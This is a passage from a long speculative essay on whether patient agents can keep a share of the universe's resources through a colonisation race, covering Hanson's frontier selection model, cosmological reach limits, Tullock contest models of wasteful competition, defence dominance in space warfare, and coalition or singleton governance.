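| 10 light years | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% of light speed |
| 20 light years | 10,000 | 120 | 40 | 12.5% |
| 30 light years | 1 million | 320 | 60 | 7.9% |

The fastest lineage launches just as growth starts to slow. Hanson shows more generally that if seeds face the same risk in every light year, colonists at the front don't launch until local growth has begun to slow.

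He also shows that, at a stable frontier, on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony. If two regularly survived, the lineage could launch a little earlier or aim a little further and still survive. Descendants that did so would pull ahead, so competition leads lineages to use every surplus to expand faster.

This is very bad for early spenders. If a colony in the example spends a tenth of its output on exploration for its own sake, its stock of seeds takes about 22 years instead of 20 to grow tenfold. If it waits until it has 10,000 seeds, its average speed drops to 11.8 per cent of light speed, and after 1,000 light years it is 444 years behind a colony that doesn't spend early. If it launches on schedule, it sends about 4,000 seeds, of which 0.4 survive on average, and after ten hops its expected number of descendants is 0.0001.

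The most important assumption is that nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard against seeds that travel at a large fraction of light speed. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists' values vary enough for selection to act on, that colonies decide for themselves, and that the race has gone on long enough for selection to dominate. He doesn't claim that only these assumptions are reasonable. Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, he gave a similar set at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

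The race doesn't burn everything. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A colony in a hurry skips projects that take too long to yield a return, and he suggests that collecting most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass may be too slow. If so, a patient agent could still use the stars after the race had consumed the asteroids.

Whether starlight is useful in the race depends on how quickly collectors can be built, though. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate in *Eternity in six hours* that self-copying machines could take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. If that is right, starlight could be tapped quickly enough to help racers, and they would use it. This would use up Mercury, but collecting a star's light for a few centuries leaves the star in place.

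Hanson concludes that selection should make colonists at the front mainly value whatever keeps them there. The model supports a weaker claim, because a patient colony that launches the same seeds at the same time as a pure replicator stays at the front just as long. Hanson also finds, in patient agents' favor, that once the frontier has settled into a steady wave, colonists have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with it. But they discount anything that falls behind the wave, which is where a curious agent hopes to spend its resources.

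### Colonies that stay behind

Nearly all of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the frontier. Even colonies with the best strategy fall back through bad luck, and others have then taken the good oases. They spend longer at each stop, send slower seeds and fall back further. In his later chapter, Hanson describes them as increasingly desperate for any long shot that might return them to the front. If colonists only chased the frontier, they would leave behind little except wrecked seeds and abandoned colonies.

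But if a launch doesn't quite exhaust a colony, the few colonists left can give up the chase and develop the oasis. Even if this happens only rarely, the settled oases can later send seeds to their empty neighbours, and the whole region soon fills up. Hanson assumes that conquering a developed oasis takes far more resources than it yields, so the first settlers keep what they have.

The settled region therefore belongs to whichever lineages leave settlers behind. If patient agents and pure replicators each make up half the frontier, but patient agents leave settlers at one oasis in 100 and replicators at one in 10,000, patient agents end up with 99 per cent of the settled oases. Hanson thinks selection works only weakly against leaving a few settlers, so the outcome could depend on fairly arbitrary details of how colonists behave.

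This makes deferral easier in one way, because a colony can stop racing once it is too far back to affect the frontier, even if the race continues elsewhere. The 99 per cent, however, depends on what the replicators want. A replicator that cares only about being at the front would abandon its old oases, but one that wants as many copies of itself as possible would settle them too, and then neither side would have an advantage. Colonists also face a trade-off over when to stop. Those who stop earlier can settle more of the empty oases around them, but a lineage that stops too early loses its place at the front and the chance to leave settlers further out.

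Early spenders might also get some of the leftover resources. Hanson notes that a slower wave could follow the first and use resources that were too slow for the first colonists. A wave travelling at 79 per cent of the leaders' speed covers about half as much volume. An agent that wanted slow-growing resources anyway could therefore lose the race and still find plenty to use, as long as the leaders hadn't left settlers everywhere.

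### Why selection runs out of room

Shulman accepts that any handicap would eventually be fatal in an endless universe. If two civilisations start 10 light years apart and one is slower by one part in a trillion, the faster one can begin to enclose the slower one after 10 trillion light years of travel. The slower one might keep a sphere billions of light years across, but that is a negligible part of an endless universe.

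His reply is that nobody can travel that far. Space is expanding, which carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, but none farther. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of the ones we can observe. Shulman's slower civilisation would start to be enclosed only at about 600 times the distance to the region's edge.

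The expansion of the universe doesn't magnify a small speed disadvantage, if distances are measured by how far apart galaxies are now. Ord points out that a ship that maintains a fixed fraction of light speed covers that same fraction of the distance light does. A slowdown of one part in a trillion therefore reduces a civilisation's final reach by about 0.017 light years, or six light days.

The race would still take a very long time. Ord estimates that travellers moving at light speed could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90 per cent within 60 billion and 99 per cent within 100 billion. After about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will have permanently lost contact with all the others, and the inhabitants of our Local Group will be able to reach only its 55 galaxies. Rivals outside the group could then take nothing from them, but rivals inside it still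 could. Some agents might prefer to wait even longer, until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy.

These limits depend on the standard cosmological model, in which constant dark energy keeps speeding up the universe's expansion. Ord says this isn't settled. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, the reachable region might have no edge, and Shulman would need another reason to expect the race to end.

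Hanson largely accepted the argument in a comment under Shulman's post. He agreed that an agent with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only after the oasis had fallen too far behind the frontier to matter in the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

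That is a good answer about self-control, since a probe needn't be tempted by anything, but a weaker one about foresight, because someone still has to work out when an oasis no longer matters. Hanson's condition about the initial frontier also matters, because patience can preserve a share, but an agent that starts with 1 per cent of the frontier can't expect to finish with half of the galaxies just by waiting.

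Hanson and Shulman both describe a race of many short hops, which gives selection many rounds to act. Hanson explicitly assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cover a million light years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg argue instead that a probe that can lie inert between stars can also lie inert between galaxies, and that the main difference is a longer wait. They think two or three generations of probes would be enough to colonise every reachable star.

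If they are right, selection has hardly any time to favour one strategy over another, and the outcome depends mainly on who launches first and with what instructions. But the expansion of space gradually slows a probe that coasts directly to its target, while one that stops along the way can accelerate again. The next table compares the reach that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate for coasting probes with the reach that Ord's rule gives for ships that keep up their speed.

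| Launch speed | Reach if it coasts | Galaxies within that reach | Reach if it regains speed at stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 8.3 billion light years |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 13.2 billion light years |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 16.3 billion light years |

(The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies.)

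At half the speed of light, stopping to accelerate again doubles the reach and gives access to about eight times as many galaxies. At 99 per cent, a single flight already covers more than half of the reachable volume. Slow racers therefore have a strong reason to stop often, so selection acts over more generations. There are far fewer generations if they travel from galaxy to galaxy instead of from star to star.

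### What the last bit of speed costs

A patient agent gains little from the end of the race if the racers have burned everything by then. Carlsmith's replicator burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Shulman imagined replicators behind the frontier taking solar systems apart to build many-stage rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up. They might also dismantle whole clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, so they could advise the leaders on how to go very slightly faster.

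Reaching other galaxies needn't use nearly this much. *Eternity in six hours* estimates that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch fusion-powered probes at 80 per cent of light speed towards every galaxy they could reach. Each probe would carry a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, still only about a millionth of what it will produce in its lifetime. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on technology that nobody has built, including the tiny replicator and solar collectors built from material mined on Mercury, but their estimates leave a lot of room for error.

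Those estimates cover the resources needed to arrive, but racers need more to arrive first. Higher speeds take more launch energy and more fuel for braking. They also make dust more dangerous, because a smaller grain can destroy the probe. For antimatter-powered probes at 99 per cent of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 must set out for one to survive the longest flights. The other rows of this table extend their formulas to higher speeds, with everything else unchanged.

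| Launch speed | Probes needed for one to arrive | Sunlight needed to launch to all reachable galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of light speed | 31 | 2.3 hours |
| 99.9% | 17,000 | 3.5 years |
| 99.99% | 220 billion | 1 billion years |

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes three and a half years of sunlight, which a civilisation could easily spare. The next step adds less than a tenth of a per cent and takes about a tenth of all the light the Sun will ever produce. Better shielding would greatly reduce these figures, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention a magnetic field or a lightweight shield flying ahead of the probe. But probes already travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light can gain only about 1 per cent more, because nothing can travel faster than light.

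Carlsmith's example therefore best fits slower probes, which could still make much larger gains. Depending on their engines, those gains could take an enormous amount of fuel. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, a fission rocket that could brake a 30-gram replicator from 99 per cent of light speed would weigh more than Jupiter, while an antimatter rocket would weigh about 3 kilograms. Carlsmith says that how bad the burning gets depends on the physics, and that he isn't an expert on it.

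Tiny gains could still matter a lot to rivals that start close together. The last step in the table would put a probe about 15 million light years further ahead by the time it neared the edge of the reachable region. Civilisations 10 or even a million light years apart might well spend the resources needed for that step, because whichever didn't would be overtaken. Only civilisations that start much further apart, such as a billion light years, would gain little from it.

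### When burning stops being worth it

Shulman also argues that the incentive to burn fades as the reachable universe fills up. A small early advantage can lead to a huge number of descendant colonies, but near the end there are few left to found. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last places they claimed, and could cut back well before then.

In a simple model, galaxies are spread evenly through a ball, and the frontier moves outward from the centre. At any point an agent can burn every galaxy claimed so far to gain an extra 1 per cent of those still unclaimed. When the frontier has covered a tenth of the distance, there are 999 unclaimed galaxies for each claimed one, so each galaxy burned gains about ten. Halfway out there are only seven, and each galaxy burned gains 0.07 of a galaxy. The agent breaks even at 21 per cent of the distance, when the frontier has passed about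 1 per cent of all the galaxies, and after that burning loses more than it gains.

On these terms, a patient agent would stop after burning at most about 1 per cent of the total. If burning gained it 10 per cent of the unclaimed galaxies instead, it would stop at about 9 per cent. A pure replicator that cared only about speed would keep burning until nothing was left to claim, so a patient agent should hope that only the replicator's galaxies burn.

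This calculation covers each agent separately, but rivals can waste far more together than any of them would alone. If two agents burn the same amount trying to get ahead of each other, they use up their galaxies and neither gains a lead.

### The contest model

Economists often analyse this kind of waste with a model called a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Several rivals compete for a prize worth 1. Each gets a share equal to its own spending divided by everyone's spending. If an agent spends x and the total is X, it ends up with:

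x/X − x

Spending slightly more raises the agent's share at a rate of (X − x)/X² per unit. The agent keeps spending until that rate falls to 1, because beyond that point each extra unit spent brings in less than one unit. If there are n equal rivals, each spends (n − 1)/n².

| Rivals | Spent by each | Spent in total | Left for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
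| 100 | 0.99% | 99% | 0.01% |

Ten patient agents could all make the best choice available and still end up with only 1 per cent of the prize each, because together they spend the other 90 per cent competing for it. Any agent that spent less would end up with even less.

The result depends heavily on how much extra spending helps. In the basic model, an agent that spends twice as much as a rival gets twice the share. In a version where spending matters less, each agent's share is proportional to the tenth root of its spending, so spending twice as much as a rival makes its share just 7 per cent larger. Ten rivals would then spend 9 per cent of the prize in total, leaving each with 9.1 per cent of it.

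Space colonisation could resemble either version. The basic model is closer to a race between neighbours with slow engines, who can always gain a decisive advantage by spending more resources. The weaker version is closer to a race between very distant civilisations whose probes already fly at almost the speed of light, where even enormous spending hardly changes who arrives first. Deferral is much more attractive in the second case, and nobody knows which case is more likely.

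### Agreements to slow the race

Rivals who want the resources for later can all gain by agreeing to spend less on the contest. If all ten spend a tenth as much, they divide the prize exactly as before, but each keeps 9.1 per cent of it instead of 1 per cent. They don't need to share any values for this to work, because even a curious civilisation and a paperclip maximiser both want resources to be left at the end.

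Carlsmith regards this as the easier part of the problem, because everybody involved wants the waste to stop. He hopes that better technology will help agents make credible and stable commitments, which they will need because the agreement is very tempting to break. If nine rivals keep to the lower level of spending, the tenth does best by spending about 20 per cent of the prize. It then wins 72 per cent of the prize and keeps 51 per cent after subtracting what it spent, while each of the others keeps about 2 per cent.

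The agreement would also have to be in force before the first independent launch, and the probes would have to carry it with them. Hanson argues that the home region can punish unauthorised colonists only while it is still growing or innovating quickly enough to overrun them. Once growth slows and varied colonists are moving away fast enough, no threat or reward from home can affect them much.

The group as a whole should have plenty of time to negotiate an agreement. Ord estimates that a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach for ever, or one part in 5 billion of what anyone can reach. At that rate, losing 1 per cent would take 50 million years. A thousand years of talks would save more galaxies than they lost if they kept even a millionth of the reachable galaxies from burning. But the loss is this small only if everyone waits. A civilisation with a neighbour 10 light years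 away can lose everything if it delays ten years and the neighbour doesn't.

Some cooperation could continue after launch. Hanson suggests that an intense race might favour "threads", groups of related colonies that cooperate along the same path. They could keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. This would save resources within each thread, though the threads would still race one another.

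Pure replicators, or "locusts", are harder to make deals with. Carlsmith imagines proposing to a paperclip maximiser that both sides stop burning galaxies, and it would gladly accept. A locust would refuse, because it wants to burn resources to expand as fast as possible. Holding back in the hope that the locust will do the same doesn't help either, since it has no interest in what restraint would achieve.

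When nine patient agents face a replicator that has resources worth 20 per cent of the prize and spends all of them, an agreement among the nine helps them but also helps the replicator. If they don't cooperate, the replicator wins about 22 per cent of the prize and each of them is left with 0.75 per cent. If they agree on the level of spending that is best for them as a group, each is left with 3.4 per cent, more than four times as much, but the replicator's share rises to 45 per cent. The replicator will only use its share to expand, so patient agents that care about who holds the rest of the prize, and not just about how much they have left, may prefer to keep racing.

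The nine might also be able to make a deal with the replicator, depending on what it wants. If it wants speed for its own sake, they have nothing to offer. But if it wants as much territory as possible, they could give it 45 per cent of the galaxies in return for calling off the race. It would get as much as it could have won by racing, and each of the nine would keep 6.1 per cent instead of 3.4 per cent. Such a replicator wouldn't want to burn a galaxy it could occupy, so it would have something to gain from a peaceful division. But it would also have a reason to break the agreement as soon as it could take more, so the nine would have to be able to stop it.

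## Whether resources can be held safely after expansion

Competition can continue after every galaxy within reach has an owner, because agents can still take galaxies from one another. A patient agent that starts exploring at that point has less left for defence. If a neighbour can exploit this, the patient agent is in the same position as an early spender. Hanson's settlers keep their oases only because he assumes that conquering a developed oasis takes far more resources than it yields. The deferral argument works only if that assumption is true or some political arrangement makes it unnecessary.

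Rob Wiblin, who presented an analysis of intergalactic war for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks it matters a great deal whether the universe ends up mostly peaceful or mostly violent. The outcome depends partly on whether attack or defence takes fewer resources.

### What an owner must spend on defence

Suppose an attacker has to spend k units of resources to overcome each unit that an owner spends on defence, and that both sides use up what they spend. Defence dominance means that k is much greater than 1. If the owner holds H units and a rival will spend all of its R units on an attack, the owner needs R/k units of defence. The fraction it has left to consume is:

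1 − R/(k × H)

This works if the owner can gather its defences in one place. If its holdings are too far apart for the defences at one to protect another, the rival can concentrate its whole force on a few of them. The owner then does best to guard every holding equally and accept that it will lose some.

| Attacker's spending per unit of defence (k) | Left to consume: one place, equally rich rival | One place, rival nine times as rich | Many distant places, equally rich rival |
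|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 47% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 94% |

For example, if k is 100 and the holdings are scattered, the owner puts a tenth of its resources into defence and the rival overruns a tenth of its places, so the owner keeps 90 per cent of 90 per cent, or 81 per cent.

A rival that wants to end up richer is much easier to deter. If the owner puts a fraction x of its holdings into defence, the rival must spend k times as much to win the remaining 1 − x. The rival therefore loses resources by attacking whenever x is above 1/(k + 1), however rich it is. If k is 10, the owner needs to spend only about 9 per cent of its holdings on defence, and even if k is 1, it can keep half.

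How a pure replicator would treat its rivals depends on what it wants. If it wants as many copies of itself as possible, it would not start a war that left it with fewer. But if it only wants more territory, it has no other use for its resources once the unclaimed galaxies are gone, so it could spend everything on weapons without giving up anything it values. Carlsmith worries about arms races with rivals of this sort, because a locust that likes building weapons has no reason to agree to smaller arsenals, just as it has no reason to stop burning galaxies.

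Defences also have to last. If an owner has a fixed stock of resources and its defences use up 1 per cent of the original amount every million years, it has nothing left after 100 million years, even if nobody ever attacks. A rival can meanwhile save its resources and choose when to strike.

### Why distance may protect an owner

Millidge's essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* makes the most detailed case for defence dominance. He imagines a war between civilisations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light years apart. Each civilisation can use all the energy of its galaxy and has no technology left to discover. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and more than it could hope to gain by colonising whatever was left. The war might last millions or even billions of years and would leave both sides with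 permanently fewer resources.

One reason to expect this is that a weapon slower than light gives some warning, because light from its launch arrives first. The next table shows how much warning a defender that saw the launch would have.

| Distance | Weapon at 99% of light speed | Weapon at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Sun | 5 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 light years | 37 days | 9 hours |
| 2.5 million light years | 25,000 years | 250 years |

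Distance is a good defence between galaxies, a weaker one between stars, and almost useless within a solar system. While technology is still improving, distance also makes weapons go out of date. A weapon launched from Andromeda would reach the Milky Way about 2.5 million years after its designers finished it, and the defender could use that time to invent countermeasures.

A laser gives no warning, but it is hard to aim. Millidge thinks arrays built around stars could focus a beam on a spot perhaps a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. A habitat that drifted unpredictably by 6 centimetres a year would be 300 kilometres from where the attacker expected it when the beam arrived.

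Invasion is harder still, because invaders have to stop at their destination. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that an invasion ship can't count on finding anything there to slow it down, so it must carry its own braking fuel, and accelerating that fuel takes more energy. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, an antimatter rocket that can brake from 99 per cent of light speed weighs about a hundred times as much as its cargo. For the same launch energy, an attacker could therefore send roughly a hundred times as much mass to destroy a target as to occupy it.

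The owner can also use its resources before the invaders arrive. With 25,000 years' warning, it could consume or destroy much of what they were coming for, and a conqueror that expected this would have less reason to set out. An agent that wants total discovery would also benefit from using the resources early, because nobody can take away a discovery it has already made. But if it had planned to explore for billions of years using energy from starlight, 25,000 hurried years would be a poor substitute.

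Millidge says he isn't a physicist and that his conclusions can't be relied on if anyone finds a way to travel faster than light. He also makes two exceptions that matter for patient agents. An attacker that hates the defender might fight even if it would lose more than it gained, and a first strike could defeat a young, unprepared civilisation using few resources. At the end of the race, many of a patient agent's galaxies would be newly settled and poorly defended. It would have to fortify them before it explored much, and stay as wary as its neighbours for a very long time.

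### Weapons that destroy without conquering

The need to spend energy on braking protects an owner from conquest, but not from an attacker that only wants to destroy. *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial civilisations, estimates that well-placed nuclear explosives could give everyone on the Earth's land surface a lethal dose of neutron radiation with about 10^20 joules, roughly the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in ten minutes. That amount would be negligible for a civilisation that could use all of its star's energy, and one with a whole galaxy could do the same to a great many planets.

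This estimate is for unprotected people. Machines buried in rock, with copies elsewhere, would be much harder to destroy. But a curious agent may have protected a planet throughout the race because of the life on it, and the agent can't move that life underground or keep a copy elsewhere.

Large structures are vulnerable as well. A commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* thinks defence will probably win but sees this vulnerability as a major counterargument. The most efficient structures in space may be soft targets because they can't change position fast enough. If an attacker fires a laser from 10 light years away, its information about the target is only 20 years old when the beam arrives. A small habitat could escape by drifting half a millimetre a second, but a shell of solar collectors as wide as the Earth's orbit would have to move at about half a kilometre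 a second, and it has to stay around its star. An owner might therefore have to replace its best collectors with smaller, less efficient ones. If those gathered half as much energy, the owner would lose half its energy supply, even before using any to build weapons.

Chain reactions could be worse. The commenter mentions making stars explode, collapsing them into black holes, and triggering vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical event in which a patch of space falls into a lower energy state and the change spreads at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. An agent with very few resources might be able to start it. No local defence would stop it, so the only protection would be to prevent anyone anywhere from trying. The expansion of space would limit the damage, because the decay could not spread to galaxies that light can no longer reach.

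Another commenter found it contradictory to believe in both vacuum decay and defence dominance. The first replied that defence dominance means only that whoever reaches resources first can easily keep them from others who want them, and that vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. This definition is reasonable, but under it defence dominance alone doesn't make an owner safe.

### How confident anyone can be

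Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that space warfare favours defence. Their confidence surprises him, though he doesn't argue that attack will win.

The commenter puts the chance of defence dominance at about 80 per cent and concludes that leaving pure replicators unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Both figures are personal estimates, supported by a short verbal argument about distance and cost. The second figure also assumes that replicators would take or ruin nothing if defence is dominant and everything if it isn't.

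The same commenter guesses, based on what well-informed people have reported, that there is about a 40 per cent chance that agents in our universe could cause vacuum decay. If somebody eventually did so in half the cases where it was possible, that would add a 20 per cent risk. If the two risks are independent, the combined expected loss would be 36 per cent. The commenter would still want serious precautions wherever defence isn't dominant, or while nobody knows whether it is.

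### Alliances that can't break

Politics might determine whether agents can hold resources safely if weapons don't. Bostrom considers a general war over resources and asks whether eudaemonic agents would die out, as less efficient species usually do. He doubts that such a war would pit all the eudaemonic agents against all the others, since alliances would probably be mixed. He suggests that advanced agents, unlike human states, might use mind-scanning and technology for controlling motivation to bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they have done so.

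Rival coalitions would then have to make offers to agents that hadn't yet joined one. Suppose two blocs each hold 45 per cent of all resources, a patient agent holds the other 10 per cent, and any majority can defeat the rest. The patient agent decides who wins, so it can ask for much more than protection. If one bloc already holds 60 per cent, the agent has no bargaining power, because that bloc can win without it. After the victory, members of the winning coalition couldn't desert or betray one another, so a eudaemonic agent among them would be permanently safe.

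A patient agent has an advantage here over the eudaemonic agents in Bostrom's story because it has kept its full share of resources. The eudaemonic agents are less productive than their rivals and bring less to an alliance. But Bostrom assumes nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, and he expects even a successful war to be wasteful and risky.

This argument depends mainly on permanent commitment. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi explains that without it, a settlement may not last. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 per cent of the disputed resources. But the extra resources may make it stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more later.

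Suppose two sides repeatedly divide all their resources according to their chances of winning. If each side's chance is proportional to its holdings, a 60–40 split is stable. If it is proportional to the square of its holdings, the weaker side's share falls from 40 per cent to 31, then 16, then 4. The weaker side might therefore prefer to fight at the start, when its chances are best.

Assadi discusses several possible remedies. The parties could leave valuable deposits with a third party and forfeit them if they broke the agreement. They could show each other their source code. They could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement without taking orders from either side.

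All of this depends on detecting tricks in a design that a rival helped produce, which is hard. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which entrants wrote software that seemed to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program looked harmless but could be fooled by an object with very little nuclear material, so a country could pretend to dismantle weapons it kept. Future agents may be much better at finding such tricks, but they may also be much better at hiding them. If the agents are large neural networks, they may not understand their own code well enough to prove anything with it.

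### Whether only a singleton can end selection

Bostrom regards a permanent winning alliance as a kind of singleton, and he would rather create one without a war. He also argues that only a singleton would be enough to stop selection, because a power that protects eudaemonic activities within its own borders can stop selection there but not between powers. Powers that maximise their productivity outperform those that don't, which end up poor, extinct or forced to change their policies.

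That last step is open to question once expansion is over. A neighbour that grows faster can't claim new territory, because none is left. If it can't take anyone else's either, its growth doesn't harm the curious agent. Bostrom's argument therefore holds during the race for territory, or when attacking takes few resources, but if defence is much stronger than attack, many independent owners could live as they liked.

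Assadi's conditions for avoiding an "evolutionary" future leave open the possibility that resources can be held safely after expansion. He calls a future evolutionary if competition drives it somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen. This may have happened when farmers displaced hunter-gatherers. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease, but they could feed more people on the same land and tended to win fights over it. He thinks an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage.

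His example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, its members divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved along by one place each day. They needed no outside authority because they enforced the rules themselves. This would be much harder between galaxies, since a neighbour in Andromeda would see a promise broken here 2.5 million years late.

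His example of a defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The islanders' safety depended on other people's technology and ended when navigation improved. An agent protected only by the difficulty of crossing space could lose its protection in the same way. The expansion of the universe offers more permanent protection, but only between groups of galaxies and only after about 150 billion years.

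Assadi mentions the deferral strategy as a way to use a defensive advantage, but he is unsure whether people would be willing to wait that long.

He also gives a formula for the least probability that a person should assign to an evolutionary future, if they think that one is inevitable without any of the three conditions:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

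Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers. Setting the first two probabilities at 70 per cent and the third at 50 per cent gives about 25 per cent. Replacing the 50 per cent with the commenter's 20 per cent gives about 10 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, someone equally confident in each condition would have to give each at least a 79 per cent chance of holding when the ones before it had failed. The true figure could be higher than the formula gives, because a world government might do nothing about competition or might fall apart. Assadi notes that even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth stops supporting life.

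### A settlement that everyone prefers

Agents might also divide the universe by agreement, without anyone ruling it. In Forethought's interview with Carlsmith, the host imagined bargains that last indefinitely and give everyone a share of the future that they consider pretty good, though not ideal. Carlsmith replied that rational agents who can make permanent commitments will reach some such bargain almost by definition. It is doubtful whether agents can make such commitments, because a lasting settlement has to survive changes that nobody foresaw when they signed it, which is especially hard if technology is still improving.

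The host also suggested that everyone except the locusts form a coalition and restrain any locust that refused to join. Carlsmith found this plausible but disliked treating one group as the enemy of civilisation. He pointed out that agents can value power for its own sake to different degrees, and said he would like bargains to include all of them where possible.

Wealth may make bargaining easier. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that prosperity gives people more to steal but also makes each additional dollar matter less to them, and that the second effect is strong enough for war to lose its appeal. This argument is less reassuring about patient agents, because those most willing to defer value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Such an agent is indifferent between keeping half of everything and tossing a coin for all of it, so only the resources a war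 would use up or destroy deter it from fighting.

### Competition inside a territory

An agent that is safe from its neighbours may still face competition among its own colonies, workers and perhaps many copies of itself, since any that put more effort into expanding can grow at the expense of the others. In the interview, Carlsmith described a being that had won everything and still had to govern a civilisation full of such competition. He said the most pessimistic people think that competition exists wherever there is variation and selection, so ending all of it would take "a kind of fractal totalitarianism", with control at every scale.

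Regular inspection may be enough to keep an owner in control. A subagent that starts with a millionth of its owner's resources and grows 1 per cent a year faster than the rest would control half of them after about 1,400 years. But if the owner inspects everything once a century and cuts the subagent back to its original share, the subagent never controls more than about three millionths.

But the inspections have to keep pace with growth. Bostrom thinks uploads could double their numbers in days or less. At one doubling a day, a group that started with a millionth of the resources would match everyone else in about 20 days.

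The long distances that protect an owner from its neighbours also prevent it from controlling its own colonies. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so an order from one side takes at least 100,000 years to reach the other. A central government could stop a distant subagent from taking over in that time only if the subagent's advantage was below about 0.014 per cent a year.

Bostrom's solution is to give each colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require it to give its descendants the same desire. Checking standards would rise as technology improved. If the chance of a defector started at one in 1,000 per generation and fell tenfold each time, a lineage would have about a 0.11 per cent chance of ever producing one. If the chance stayed at one in 1,000, a lineage would have a 63 per cent chance of producing a defector within 1,000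 generations. He adds that a singleton could postpone colonisation until its methods were good enough.

An owner can restrain competition without getting rid of everything that lacks eudaemonic values. Besides taxes and subsidies, Bostrom suggests banning only the most dangerous types of agent. Unconscious robots that owned property could even be useful, because they might increase total resources enough to make up for the larger share they would take. A curious agent could likewise let its mines and power stations compete with one another, as long as none of them could take over its observatories.

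### The price of enforced peace

Whether independent owners need a common government for security depends largely on k, the ratio of the resources an attacker needs to win to those the defender uses. Suppose a government that kept the peace used 10 per cent of everyone's resources. Two equally rich neighbours, each with its holdings in one place, would be better off under it if k were below 10, because each would otherwise need more than 10 per cent of its resources for defence. If an owner had to be ready for nine such neighbours to attack together, the government would be worth having up to a k of 90. Above 90, it would use more resources than the armies it replaced, though people might still want it to prevent something like vacuum decay.

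Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk wanted strong government even in a universe where defenders had the advantage, because some independent owners might use their territory to create enormous suffering. Nobody could fight a just war against them, since the same defences would protect a torturer as well as a harmless explorer.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least from locust-like agents, but he finds the likely methods frightening. Authorities might forbid people to create minds with certain values, or limit reproduction, growth, colonisation and new technology. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who support central control also tend to picture the version they would like best, and may get a much worse one. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton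 would reduce some risks but increase the risk of a permanent, oppressive global regime.

Even a mild government might leave little to be curious about. Carlsmith worries about stagnation, incompetence, and rulers who behave like guilds and monopolies, keeping out anyone who might do better. He lists learning, discovery, exploration and experimentation among the things that could end. A patient agent might then win its share of resources and keep its goal, but not be allowed to use those resources by the authority protecting them.

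Bostrom is more optimistic, arguing that a singleton needn't forbid novelty because it could step in later if some development threatened its constitution. This is convincing for developments that grow slowly and stay near an authority that can stop them, but not for an experiment that could destroy everything at once or a colony that even the fastest message would take 100,000 years to reach.

How freely the agent could explore would depend on the subject. Mathematics, music, astronomy and the history of dead worlds threaten nobody, so a sensible government would have no reason to restrict them. Extreme physics might need permission. The strictest controls would probably fall on designing new kinds of mind and letting them develop their own values, since this could produce pure replicators. An agent that had waited billions of years to learn what other minds could be like might therefore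 be limited to the kinds its government approved.

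## Deciding when to stop waiting

A patient agent with a secure share and the freedom to explore still has to decide when to start. Each year it can put its output into further growth or into exploration, and waiting usually gives it more resources to explore with.

### When the end date is known

Suppose the agent owns factories, power stations and computers that produce 2 per cent of their own value each year. It can use this output to build more of them or to explore, but it can't turn the factories themselves into discoveries. It knows the date after which it can no longer act, and it cares only about how much it explores in total before then.

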